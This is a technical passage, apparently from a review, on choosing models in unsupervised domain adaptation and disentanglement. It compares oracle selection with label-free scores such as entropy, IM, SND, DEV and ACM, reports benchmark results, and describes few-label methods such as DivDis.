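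The models chosen using IM from the pool of all algorithms also appear to have done worse, on average, than no adaptation. The unadapted model averaged 71.5 per cent on the same tasks in the first experiment, though on a different part of the target images.

SND chose models no better than random guessing. Reversing the score, so that the model with the lowest value was chosen, raised the average by about 60 points. But Musgrave and colleagues tried this only after seeing that SND seemed to rank models backwards, which they could not have known without target labels. Like orientation, the direction of the score was a binary choice that mattered more than any difference between algorithms.

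Pooling all the algorithms makes the choice especially hard. When Musgrave and colleagues fixed the algorithm and used a score only to choose its settings and checkpoint, some pairs worked well. The first column below is the algorithm's lead over the unadapted model with oracle selection, averaged over the eleven tasks, and the others are the points lost by using a label-free score:

| Algorithm | Lead with oracle | Lost with IM | Lost with DEV |
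|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 7.7 | 9.3 | 5.5 |
| MCC | 6.8 | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| BNM | 6.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| BSP | 0.7 | 1.2 | 9.1 |

Subtracting the losses from the leads gives only a rough estimate, because the two come from separate runs and different target images, and a few losses are missing. By that estimate, MCC chosen by DEV keeps about half its lead, while DANN chosen by IM falls below the unadapted model. The small loss for BSP chosen by IM is less useful than it seems because BSP's lead was almost zero.

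A user would also need to know beforehand which pair to trust. Losses varied widely between tasks for most pairs, and even the average losses in the table were calculated using target labels. Musgrave and colleagues consider consistency more important than a good average, and would welcome a score that worked reliably with just one algorithm.

### Should the target labels go into training?

A user who has target labels can measure accuracy on them instead of using label-free scores. You et al. and Musgrave et al. both object, as others have in semi-supervised learning, that such labels should go into training. The task then becomes *semi-supervised* domain adaptation, which has different methods and baselines. On this view, an unsupervised method uses no target labels for any purpose, including choosing a model.

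Several experiments support using the labels for training. Ganin and colleagues adapted a model from 100,000 artificial traffic signs to real ones, then added 430 labelled real signs, ten per class, to the training data. Training with both the labelled signs and about 31,000 unlabelled ones gave a lower error than training with either alone.

Lee and colleagues skipped unsupervised adaptation and fine-tuned a trained source model on a few target labels. With three labels per class, this beat three leading source-free methods on OfficeHome. It worked even with one label per class for training and one for validation, and the result depended little on which examples were chosen. They attribute this to the similarity between source and target, since models with only general pretraining overfitted badly to so few labels.

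The advantage was much larger on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs in which the mix of species differs greatly between locations. The three unsupervised methods scored between 22.6 and 28.6 per cent, all below the unadapted model's 29.2. Training on a few target labels gave about 55 per cent, according to the comparison in *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation*. That paper's own method reached 67.8 with a checkpoint chosen without labels. A few labels therefore do not always beat a newer unsupervised method, but this one uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator already trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures.

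Despite these results, selection may sometimes be a better use of target labels than training. In the weak-supervision experiments, five labels per class helped more in selection than in training. Kay and colleagues lost only about 2 points when they used up to 100 random target labels to choose among adapted models. If those labels covered 65 classes, they would average fewer than two per class for training.

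### The oracle as an upper bound

Musgrave and colleagues used oracle selection in their own first experiment. They defend it as a way to find an algorithm's upper bound, which helps separate poor training from poor selection. For example, ADDA, an adversarial method related to DANN, averaged 5 points lower than the unadapted model on Office31 even with oracle selection. A better label-free score could not have brought ADDA up to the unadapted model's average, at least with the settings they tried.

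The defence supports claims about what an algorithm can achieve, but not rankings of algorithms for users who have no labels. In the table above, DANN has a larger lead than MCC with oracle selection, but MCC is ahead with either IM or DEV. The bound also tends to rise with the number of candidates, so a comparison is fair only if each algorithm gets the same number of trials.

The baseline should also be selected by the same method as the adapted model. In the transfer between two sets of brain scans described earlier, Xiong and colleagues' best adapted model reached 93.2 per cent and their best unadapted model 88.2 when the oracle chose both. When the best label-free score for that task chose both, the figures were 85.7 and 80.9. Adaptation therefore gained about 5 points with either method. Comparing the adapted model chosen without labels (85.7) with the unadapted model chosen by the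 oracle (88.2) would wrongly suggest that adaptation had made the model worse.

Xiong and colleagues list eight label-free scores for this task. When they used the same score to choose an adapted model and an unadapted one, the adapted model did better with five of the scores and worse with the other three. The results varied a lot between runs, and the eight scores were the best of 13, judged by target labels. Still, the results show that adaptation can sometimes improve on no adaptation when models are chosen by a label-free score.

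None of the 35 papers with code stated that its models were chosen by accuracy on all target labels, so readers could not tell that the results were upper bounds.

### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers are much more open about selection. Xiong and colleagues report oracle and label-free results side by side. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) reports choosing hyperparameters and checkpoints on a separate labelled validation set and using the test set only for the final evaluation. It still describes model selection as unresolved, and cites a study whose researchers labelled 300 target samples to select models.

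Other papers select models without target labels. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) trains CDAN, a variant of DANN, and chooses its hyperparameters and stopping time using two label-free scores. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), which predicts how attractive images are to people, also uses no target validation set. For DANN, it sets the length of the schedule so that the discriminator's accuracy is about 50%. This is a reasonable check that the domains are hard to tell apart, but it cannot show whether the right images have moved together.

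Some recent papers still rely on oracle selection. *PEER pressure* (2025) is about domain generalisation, a neighbouring field in which the model sees no target data during training. It tunes hyperparameters on the target test set, as earlier work did, but it discloses this, reports the final checkpoint rather than the best one, and adds results selected with validation data made from the source. The 2025 diffusion paper takes its figures for competing methods on TerraIncognita from oracle selection.

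An experiment that reuses published hyperparameters can benefit from the labels used to choose them. Kalluri and colleagues standardised training and separated the target images used for adaptation from those used for testing. But they kept each method's published hyperparameters, because a new search would have required too much computing on top of roughly 50,000 GPU hours. If the original researchers tuned those hyperparameters on target labels, the benchmark results still benefit from those labels.

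These examples suggest that disclosure has improved, though they are too few to show how common disclosure is. Several of the statements appear only in appendices. Checking whether current code matches them would take another audit like the one from 2021.

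## Scores that stand in for target labels

The 2021 experiment tested three label-free scores, and later benchmarks covered more scores and tasks. In some settings a score came within a point of the oracle, but no score did so in all of them, and researchers usually needed target labels to find out which score to trust.

### Scores that use source labels

The simplest score is source accuracy, the share of held-out photographs that a model classifies correctly:

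$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer for photograph $i$, $y_i$ is the true label, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when they match. The score is useful only if models that do well on photographs also do well on drawings. How well this holds varies by task. In August 2026, Xiong and colleagues measured the rank correlation between scores and target accuracy on medical images. A correlation of 1 means that a score ranks models exactly as target accuracy does, and 0 means no relation. For source error, with the sign reversed so that higher is better, the correlation was 0.68 when the source and target were two sets of brain scans, but 0.07 when they were two sets of chest X-rays.

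Reverse validation trains a second model on the drawings, using the first model's predictions as labels, and adapts it back to the photographs, whose true labels are used to measure its accuracy. The method assumes that the first model's mistakes will make the second less accurate, but mistakes in the two adaptations can cancel. Suppose the first model calls every drawn cat a dog and every drawn dog a cat. If the second adaptation makes the same swap, the second model gets every photograph right, although the first got every drawing wrong. Musgrave and colleagues point out that the method also doubles the training time and normally compares only whole training runs, so choosing a checkpoint within a run requires another score.

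Importance-weighted validation, which Masashi Sugiyama and colleagues introduced in 2007, measures errors on photographs but gives more weight to photographs that resemble drawings. Let $p_S(x)$ and $p_T(x)$ be the probabilities of an input $x$ in the source and target, and $\ell(x)$ the model's error on it. With the weight $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$,

$$\sum_x p_S(x)\,w(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x p_T(x)\,\ell(x)$$

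so the weighted source error equals the target error on average. For example, suppose 80 per cent of photographs show animals from the side and 20 per cent from the front, while for drawings the shares are reversed. A model is wrong on 5 per cent of side views and 30 per cent of front views. Its plain source error is 10 per cent. The weights are 0.25 for side views and 4 for front views, which gives 0.8 × 0.25 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 × 30 = 25 per cent, the true error on drawings.

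This assumes that an input has the same label in both domains and that every kind of drawing has some counterpart among the photographs. If only one photograph in a thousand were a front view, each front-view photograph would have a weight of 800, and the score would depend on a handful of pictures. If no photographs were front views, the weight would be infinite.

Deep embedded validation (DEV) tries to control these extreme weights. You and colleagues compute the weights from a network's features instead of from raw images, because adaptation has already brought the features of the two domains closer together. They train a classifier to tell the domains apart and estimate the weight as

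$$w(x) = \frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{P(\text{target}\mid x)}{P(\text{source}\mid x)}$$

where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of source and target examples. They then use the fact that the weights should average 1. If $\bar{W}$ is the average weight in the sample and $\bar{L}$ the average weighted error, the score is

$$\text{DEV} = \bar{L} + \eta(\bar{W} - 1), \qquad \eta = -\frac{\text{Cov}(L, W)}{\text{Var}(W)}$$

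The correction reduces the effect of a sample that happens to contain too many highly weighted photographs. But $\eta$ can become very large when the weights hardly vary, so Musgrave and colleagues proposed DEV-N, which rescales the weights first.

Moving to features also weakens the first assumption. If adaptation places the features of drawn cats among those of photographed dogs, the same features no longer imply the same label. The classifier may then be unable to distinguish the domains, in which case every weight is close to 1 and DEV measures little more than the source error.

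### Scores that use only target predictions

Other scores need only the model's predictions for the drawings. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. If the model gives class $j$ the probability $p_j$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

The entropy of a model's predicted class probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. A user averages it over the drawings and keeps the model with the lowest average, assuming that confident models are usually right.

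Information maximisation (IM) adds a reward for using many classes. With $\bar{p}$ as the average prediction over all $N$ drawings,

$$\text{IM} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i)$$

and higher values are better.

Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Tune it the Right Way*, introduced soft neighbourhood density (SND), which assumes that drawings with similar predictions belong to the same class. It computes the similarity $S_{ij}$ between the predictions for each pair of drawings and converts the similarities into weights:

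$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(S_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k \ne i}\exp(S_{ik}/\tau)}, \qquad \tau = 0.05$$

The small value of $\tau$ gives nearly all the weight to close neighbours. The score is the entropy of these weights, averaged over the drawings. It is high when each drawing has many equally close neighbours.

To see how these scores can fail, take 1,000 drawings of ten species, 100 of each, and three models:

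| Model | Accuracy | Entropy (lower is better) | IM (higher is better) | SND (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every drawing a cat, with certainty | 10% | 0 | 0 | 6.91 |
| Right on 80 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence | 80% | 0.54 | 1.76 | 4.60 |
| Groups the species perfectly but gives every group the wrong name | 0% | 0 | 2.30 | 4.60 |

The first model gives "cat" a probability of 1 every time, so its entropy is $-1 \times \ln 1 = 0$, the lowest possible value. The second gives its answer a probability of 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 evenly among nine species, so its entropy is $-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln(0.1/9)$, or about 0.54. Entropy therefore ranks the only useful model last.

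IM corrects this mistake. The first model's average prediction is also "cat", so its score is 0 − 0 = 0. If the second model uses all ten names equally often, it scores $\ln 10 - 0.54 = 1.76$. The third model scores higher because its predictions are certain and cover all ten names. Renaming the classes does not change any of these scores, just as swapping "true" and "false" can leave the CCS loss unchanged.

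SND chooses the first model because it scores higher. When every prediction is the same, each drawing has 999 equally close neighbours, so the score is $\ln 999 = 6.91$. With ten tight groups, each drawing has only 99, so the score is $\ln 99 = 4.60$. Saito and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise checking that the model still fits the source data. This check is not enough, because a model can classify photographs correctly and still give every drawing the same answer. In the 2021 experiment, the models SND chose averaged 3.2 per cent accuracy even after the researchers had discarded models with low source accuracy.

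Entropy fails in the same way on real data. When Xiong and colleagues used it to choose among all algorithms on one of their brain-scan tasks, the chosen model had a balanced accuracy of 50.0 per cent in every repetition, which is what a model scores on two classes if it gives every scan the same diagnosis. When they used IM on the same pool, the chosen model scored 83.2 per cent.

When classes differ in size, IM can give a worse model a higher score. If 80 per cent of the drawings show cats and the rest show dogs, a perfect and fully confident model scores 0.50. A model that mislabels enough cats as dogs to give each answer half the time is right on only 70 per cent of the drawings but scores 0.69.

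### Agreement with clusters

Clustering can be used to check a model without relying on its confidence. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the drawings into groups by their features, and the score measures how well these groups match the model's answers. Musgrave and colleagues proposed one version, ClassAMI, which uses adjusted mutual information (AMI). AMI measures how much one grouping reveals about the other after subtracting the agreement expected by chance, so a model that labels every drawing a cat scores zero.

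The score relies on the features grouping the drawings by species. If they group them by drawing style instead, and the model's answers follow the same division, the agreement is high even though the answers are wrong. The August medical study measured the rank correlation between ClassAMI and target accuracy for models trained with one algorithm. The correlation was 0.53 on a pair of brain-scan collections and −0.51 on a pair of retinal image types, so the score tended to rank the models backwards on the retinal images.

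### Why a training loss is a poor judge

Several of these scores began as training losses. Adaptation algorithms minimise entropy or maximise IM, and batch nuclear-norm maximisation (BNM) is both an algorithm and a score. It arranges the predictions in a matrix, with one row per drawing and one column per class, and adds up the matrix's singular values. The sum is large when the predictions are confident and varied.

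A short argument shows what goes wrong when the score and the adaptation loss are the same. Training minimises $L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda L_{\text{adapt}}$. Take two weights, $\lambda_1 < \lambda_2$, and suppose that training finds the minimum for each. Write $C_1$ and $A_1$ for the first model's classification and adaptation losses, and $C_2$ and $A_2$ for the second's. Since neither model can have a higher total than the other at its own weight,

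$$C_1 + \lambda_1 A_1 \le C_2 + \lambda_1 A_2, \qquad C_2 + \lambda_2 A_2 \le C_1 + \lambda_2 A_1$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(A_2 - A_1) \le 0$, so $A_2 \le A_1$. A larger weight therefore never increases the adaptation loss, and anyone who chooses $\lambda$ by that loss will pick the largest value on the list, whatever happens to target accuracy. Real training does not find exact minima, and held-out data weaken the effect, but larger weights still tend to give a lower adaptation loss.

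Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics for Practical and Automatic Domain Adaptation*, observed this when they trained models to maximise IM. As $\lambda$ increased, IM kept rising while target accuracy fell sharply. They also trained models with two other algorithms, using nine values of $\lambda$ on each of the twelve OfficeHome tasks. CDAN works much like DANN, while MCC pushes predictions towards confidence. The table shows how many points less accurate the chosen model was than the best one:

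| Score used to choose $\lambda$ | CDAN | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 10.7 | 5.2 |
| Entropy | 3.9 | 26.2 |
| IM | 4.4 | 14.4 |
| IM plus source accuracy | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Entropy and IM did far worse with MCC, whose training loss optimizes much the same thing that these scores measure. Adding source accuracy nearly closed the gap for both algorithms, because a $\lambda$ large enough to inflate IM also lowers source accuracy.

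The combined score still failed when Chen and colleagues trained directly on IM, which pushed the drawings' features away from those of the photographs. They therefore trained a new classifier on the finished model's source features and computed IM from the new classifier's predictions. Adaptation had not used this classifier, so it could not have fitted the features to the classifier's weaknesses.

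Even then, the score could miss cases in which adaptation pulled target features into the wrong source class. Such features tended to shift when the image changed slightly. The final version, the augmentation consistency metric (ACM), therefore replaces the confidence part of IM with the share of images that the new classifier labels the same way before and after a small alteration. With CDAN and seven values of $\lambda$, ACM chose the best model on nine of the twelve OfficeHome tasks and a model within 1.5 points of the best on the other three.

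Hu, Liang and colleagues also test models on altered inputs in *Mixed Samples as Probes for Unsupervised Model Selection in Domain Adaptation*. To compute their score, MixVal, they blend pairs of target images and check whether the model's predictions for the blends are consistent with its predictions for the originals. Like confidence, consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, because consistent predictions can still be wrong.

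Comparing different algorithms creates a similar problem. A score may favour models from whichever algorithm optimises something close to it, so a score that ranks one algorithm's models well can fail when models from several algorithms are compared. On one brain-scan task, source error had a rank correlation of 0.57 with target accuracy among BNM models. When Xiong and colleagues pooled the ten highest-scoring models from each algorithm, the correlation was −0.04. Part of that drop is expected, because models that all score well are harder to rank.

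### Combining scores and models

Ensemble-based model selection (EMS) combines several scores instead of relying on one. It predicts target accuracy with a linear formula that uses source accuracy, entropy and several measures of clustering and variety. Fitting the formula requires models whose target accuracy is known, which means having target labels for a different adaptation task. The user doesn't have to label their own drawings, but the formula may not predict accuracy well on them.

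In July 2026, Xiong and colleagues proposed a method that needs no target labels from any task. It works in three steps:

1. Within each algorithm, each of 13 scores nominates one checkpoint.
2. For every target image, the method averages the nominated models' probabilities and takes the most likely class as a provisional answer.
3. From the whole pool, it chooses the checkpoint that agrees most with these answers, giving each class equal weight.

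The chosen models averaged 84.5 per cent on seven medical tasks, compared with 81.5 for the best single score and 90.8 for the oracle. A simpler version ignored the scores and took its provisional answers from the average of all the checkpoints. It reached 83.0 per cent, so agreement among the candidates was more useful than any one score on these tasks.

The method assumes that the candidate models make different mistakes. If many make the same mistake, the provisional answers will contain it too. The August study shows this risk in a related approach, which used the averaged predictions directly instead of choosing one model. On one pair of chest X-ray collections, averaging gave 55.1 per cent, while the model chosen by the best single score reached 74.9 per cent.

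### Benchmarks since 2021

Three broad benchmarks disagree about which score is best:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Among the best | Among the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musgrave and colleagues (2022) | 31, all images | Source accuracy on two collections, BNM on the other two | SND |
| Ericsson and colleagues | 21, all images | V-measure and AMI, which compare predictions with clusters | SND and two measures of cluster shape |
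| Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024), in *SKADA-Bench* | 51, with images, text, tables and brain signals | Reverse validation, importance weighting | SND, DEV, entropy |

The 2022 study tested 35 variants of the scores on a million checkpoints from ten algorithms. Source accuracy, the simplest score, was the best on average for six of the ten algorithms. Musgrave and colleagues used a rank correlation that gives extra weight to models with high scores or high accuracy, because a user keeps only the top-ranked model. On one OfficeHome task, a clustering score had an ordinary rank correlation of 0.585 with accuracy but a weighted correlation of zero, because the least accurate models had the highest scores.

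Ericsson and colleagues found weighted correlations from −0.60 to 0.65 for 15 scores. Averaged over six algorithms, adapted models chosen by the oracle reached 69.9 per cent, compared with 66.3 for V-measure, 65.6 for source accuracy, 64.5 for IM and 62.1 for entropy. An unadapted model chosen by source accuracy reached 63.5 per cent. On average, adapting was therefore worthwhile with V-measure, source accuracy or IM, but choosing by entropy gave a worse result than not adapting.

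They also tested whether a score could prevent harm by ranking the unadapted model first when adaptation had failed. For methods that adapt without the source data, they added the unadapted model, which had 56.5 per cent accuracy on OfficeHome, to the candidates. With one algorithm, the models selected by one clustering score still averaged 1.6 per cent accuracy.

Lalou and colleagues studied mainly shallow methods, which adjust ready-made features or reweight examples instead of training a deep network. They tuned 20 such methods with at least five label-free scores and, for comparison, with target labels. The correlation with accuracy was 0.71 for reverse validation, 0.56 for importance weighting, 0.34 for MixVal and at most 0.06 for DEV, SND and entropy. These correlations pool datasets of very different difficulty, which probably favours scores expressed as accuracies, because those are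 high on easy datasets. The size of an entropy also depends on the number of classes. Entropy may therefore rank models on a single dataset somewhat better than it did in these pooled results. Even for reverse validation and importance weighting, a value near 1 could accompany a true accuracy anywhere from 50 to 100 per cent.

Lalou and colleagues state that 11 of the 20 methods ranked above no adaptation when tuned with target labels, and 9 when tuned without. Their results tables do not match these counts, since both list the same average ranks, with 13 methods above no adaptation. The accuracies do differ between the tables. For instance, subspace alignment, which matches the main directions of variation in the two domains, reached 91 per cent on a mushroom dataset with target labels and 78 without. Some methods lost up to 10 per cent in overall accuracy when tuned without target labels.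 The researchers think this may be because those methods have more hyperparameters or are more sensitive to them.

### Where a score came close to the oracle

Other methods lost little when tuned without target labels. LinOT applies a single linear transformation that matches the source distribution to the target. On the eight real datasets in SKADA-Bench, an unadapted model averaged 65 per cent, LinOT tuned by reverse validation 71, and LinOT tuned with target labels 73. LinOT therefore kept most of its benefit without target labels. Among deep methods, MCC tuned by MixVal averaged 73.8 per cent on four datasets, against 74.0 with target labels and 68.5 without adaptation. The deep results come from a single split of the data, so 73.8 and 74.0 are effectively equal.

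Ericsson and colleagues found a similar case with CIFAR10-C, a set of small photographs with artificial damage such as noise or fog. TENT, a method that adapts to each batch of test images, reached 84.2 per cent accuracy with several of the scores, compared with 84.8 for the oracle and 70.6 for the unadapted model. The TENT model selected with each of the twelve scores was more accurate than the unadapted one, which suggests that most of the candidates were good.

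On the same photographs, the choice of score mattered far more for SHOT, which trains on IM and pseudo-labels. The oracle's SHOT model reached 86.2 per cent. Selecting with eleven of the twelve scores gave models with between 36 and 54 per cent (46.8 for IM), although the unadapted model was in the pool. Only selecting with RankMe, which estimates how many independent directions the features vary in, gave a model better than the unadapted one, with 78.4 per cent.

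TENT's success also did not carry over to OfficeHome, where unadapted models averaged 57.0 per cent and the best TENT models only 57.2. The TENT models chosen using the scores reached at most 55.9 per cent.

All the results within a point of the oracle come from choosing among models from a single algorithm. Chen and colleagues' experiments had only seven or nine candidates per task, and with TENT nearly any choice would have been good enough. The medical studies pooled models from nine algorithms, which makes the choice harder and the oracle harder to match.

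### Choosing the score is also a selection

Someone with 13 label-free scores must choose one, and if they use target labels to choose, model selection is no longer label-free. SKADA-Bench reports each method's result using the score that gave it the highest average target accuracy across the real datasets. Ericsson and colleagues report each score on whichever part of the target data suited it best, either the images used for adaptation or a separate set. These are reasonable ways to compare scores, but the results are somewhat better than a user without target labels could expect.

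The August study makes it possible to measure how much this second choice contributes. Its brain scans come mainly from three phases of the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). The table shows the average accuracy of the models that the 13 scores chose, the accuracy with the best of the 13, and the oracle's accuracy:

| Adaptation task | Average of 13 scores | Best of 13 | Oracle |
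|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI-1 to ADNI-2 | 78.4 | 85.7 | 93.2 |
| ADNI-1 to ADNI-3 | 72.1 | 84.5 | 94.2 |
| ADNI-2 to ADNI-1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 89.2 |

Choosing the best score instead of a random one gained 6 to 12 points on these three tasks, about half the gap between a random score and the oracle. That choice amounts to only 3.7 deciding bits.

The study's average gap to the oracle over all eleven tasks is 6.4 points, measured from the best score for each task, and it would be wider without this gain. The July study also reports a gap of 6.4 points, but for the agreement method, which used the same rule on all seven tasks. The best single score in that study, DEV-N, left a gap of 9.3 points. On the six tasks that both studies ran with the same network, the gap was about 8 points with the best score for each task and about 10 with DEV-N on every task. DEV-N was known to be the best single score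 only after the results were in, and plain DEV had been close to useless in SKADA-Bench.

The choice of test tasks can also make a score look reliable. Saito and colleagues, who introduced SND, reported that its results were close to the best possible in 80 per cent of cases. According to Chen and colleagues, however, that paper gave OfficeHome results for only two of the twelve tasks. When Chen and colleagues tested SND, the models it chose scored 2.6 and 0.7 points below the best on those two tasks, but an average of 11.4 points below the best over all twelve.

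Researchers need labels to design a score, because they can only learn whether it works by testing it where the answers are known. Chen and colleagues designed ACM by comparing earlier scores with target accuracy and correcting each failure they found. This is legitimate as long as the labels come from other tasks and the user chooses the score in advance. Whether the score works on a new task depends on how similar that task is to the old ones, which a user without labels cannot check.

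A few target labels can replace the score. In the August study, Xiong and colleagues labelled 25 scans in each brain-scan task and chose the model that was most accurate on them. Accuracy over the five tasks was 84.6 per cent, close to the 85.2 per cent from using the best score for each task. The 84.6 is slightly too high because the 25 scans were also among the hundred or so used to measure accuracy. Averaging the predictions of the models chosen using the scores gave 87.6 per cent without any target labels. On the six X-ray and retinal tasks, labelling 5 per cent of the images did better than averaging, at 75.3 per cent against 70.1, but 5 per cent of the largest collection is more than 1,300 images.

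## Methods built to produce several solutions and let a few labels choose

Some methods are designed to produce several solutions and let the user choose one with a few labels. Their developers report how many labels this takes. In the best cases, one to sixteen labels were enough, but only if training had produced a good solution.

### Why disentanglement needs outside information

A few *factors of variation*, such as an object's size, colour and position, can describe a simple picture. A *disentangled representation* is a list of numbers computed from the picture, one for each factor, so changing only the object's size changes only one number. Researchers hoped to learn such representations from unlabelled pictures.

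Most of their methods extend the variational autoencoder (VAE), in which one network compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and another reconstructs the picture from the list. The extensions add a term that encourages the numbers to vary independently, and a weight sets the strength of that term.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence is not enough. Suppose that size $a$ and brightness $b$ vary independently, each with a standard normal distribution, and define

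$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Then $u$ and $v$ are also independent and normally distributed. They determine $a$ and $b$ exactly, so the two descriptions produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. Unlabelled pictures therefore cannot show which description is right, even though a change in size alone changes both $u$ and $v$. By the theorem, infinitely many such mixtures exist for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, whether or not they are normally distributed. A method can therefore succeed only if it makes further assumptions and the data fit them.

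Real data might fit, so Locatello and colleagues also tested six methods on seven collections of simple images. They trained each method on each collection with six strengths of the added term and 50 random seeds per strength, which gave more than 12,000 models. The seed sets the random parts of training, such as the network's starting values. They scored every model on six measures of disentanglement, all of which use the true factors.

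The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variation in scores on average. Method and strength together explained 59 per cent, and the remaining 41 per cent was due to the seed. Because of the seed, runs with a poor setting often beat runs with a good one. Even the best settings can produce a bad model, so a user has to choose among finished models.

Label-free scores such as reconstruction error were not consistently related to disentanglement. Reusing settings from another dataset also helped little. When the researchers chose the best settings with one seed and applied them with another seed, the resulting model was at least as good as a randomly chosen one 80.7 per cent of the time. This fell to 59.3 per cent on a different dataset, and to 54.9 per cent when the measure of disentanglement also changed.

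### Selection with a hundred labelled images

A year later, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) asked in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* how many labels it takes to choose a model. Researchers could already pick good runs by looking at the models' output, and the team argued that this kind of supervision should be explicit.

They trained over 52,000 models on four of the datasets, with either 100 or 1,000 labelled images. Each label records the values of all the factors in an image, but 100 images are only 0.01 to 0.5 per cent of each dataset. For the selection experiment, they trained groups of 36 models without labels, using six settings with six seeds each, and kept the model in each group that scored highest on the labelled images, a choice that takes 5.2 deciding bits.

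One of the scores was the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor $z_j$, it compares the two numbers in the representation that reveal the most about that factor:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{I(r_{(1)}; z_j) - I(r_{(2)}; z_j)}{H(z_j)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of factors, $I$ measures how informative a number is about the factor, $r_{(1)}$ and $r_{(2)}$ are the most and second most informative numbers, and $H(z_j)$ is the factor's entropy. The score is 1 when, for each factor, one number determines it and the others contain no information about it.

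MIG and a similar score, computed on 100 labelled images, ranked the models much as most of the test measures did on 10,000 fresh images. A third score, SAP, was less reliable because computing it requires training a classifier for each factor. One dataset has 183 types of car, so 100 images cannot include an example of each.

Rough labels worked nearly as well as exact ones, whether each factor's values were sorted into at most five bins or each value had a 10 per cent chance of being random. Labelling only two factors per image weakened the scores more, though they remained useful. The team recommends labelling many factors coarsely rather than a few precisely. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that the measures do not always agree on what counts as disentangled, so the choice of score still matters.

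Locatello and colleagues then used the same labels for training. They added a term to the training objective that rewards predicting the labelled factors, trained on 90 per cent of the labelled images and chose a model with the other 10 per cent. With 100 accurately labelled images, this approach gave the best model in 70.5 per cent of comparisons, each on a randomly chosen dataset and measure. The figure was 67.5 per cent with noisy labels, 64.8 per cent with binned labels and 50.0 per cent (a tie) when only two factors had labels.

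As in weak supervision, more labels helped training but not selection. Training beat selection even when the researchers chose the unsupervised models by their scores on the full test set, so selection was limited by the quality of the candidate models. The unlabelled images were still needed, because a network trained on the labelled images alone did worse than either approach in the team's comparison.

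Some later papers openly use labels to choose models. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) calls unsupervised selection an open problem and tunes its models using the true factors. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) instead prefers settings that give consistent results across seeds, which needs no labels but could favour a consistent mistake. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) makes a stronger assumption, that the factors' distributions have sudden jumps, and aligns the representation with them. Its method did well on data built to have such jumps and was competitive on a standard benchmark.

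### DivDis: solutions that disagree on purpose

In these experiments, different solutions arose by chance from different seeds and settings. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, which trains for different solutions directly. In one example from the paper, every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background both get every training image right. Labeling a single image of a cow in the desert is enough to determine which classifier to keep.

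DivDis trains one network with several *heads*, small final classifiers that share the rest of the network. It minimises

$$\sum_i L_{\text{cls}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i)$$

The first term penalises each head $f_i$ for wrong answers on the labelled source data. The second is the mutual information between two heads' answers on unlabelled target data:

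$$L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of target examples on which head $i$ answers $a$ and head $j$ answers $b$. With two equally common answers, the term is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, if the heads always agree, and zero if their answers are unrelated, so that they agree half the time. It is also $\ln 2$ if they always disagree. This is deliberate, because a head and its exact reverse rely on the same feature. The third term keeps each head's mix of answers close to the expected class sizes, which discourages a head from giving every target image the same answer.

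To choose a head, the user labels the few target examples on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that gets the most right. The standard set-up uses 16 labels, which is a lot for choosing between two heads.

Lee, Yao and Finn tested the method on data where a misleading feature, or *shortcut*, predicts the training labels perfectly. In their version of Waterbirds, which pastes birds onto backgrounds, all the water birds in the training data are on water and all the land birds on land. CelebA has photographs of celebrities, and MultiNLI has pairs of sentences, where the task is to say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut in MultiNLI is the presence of words such as "never", which tend to accompany contradictions. The table gives *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of class and shortcut a model handles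 worst, such as water birds on land:

| Collection (label / shortcut) | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird / background) | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA (open mouth / lipstick) | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| CelebA (attractive / smiling) | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| CelebA (wavy hair / high cheekbones) | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| CelebA (heavy make-up / big lips) | 23.0 | 21.7 | 73.5 |
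| MultiNLI (relation / negation) | 22.8 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

Group DRO trains a model to do well on its worst group. It was unlikely to succeed here because the training data contained no examples that contradict the shortcut. Neither competing method used the unlabelled target data.

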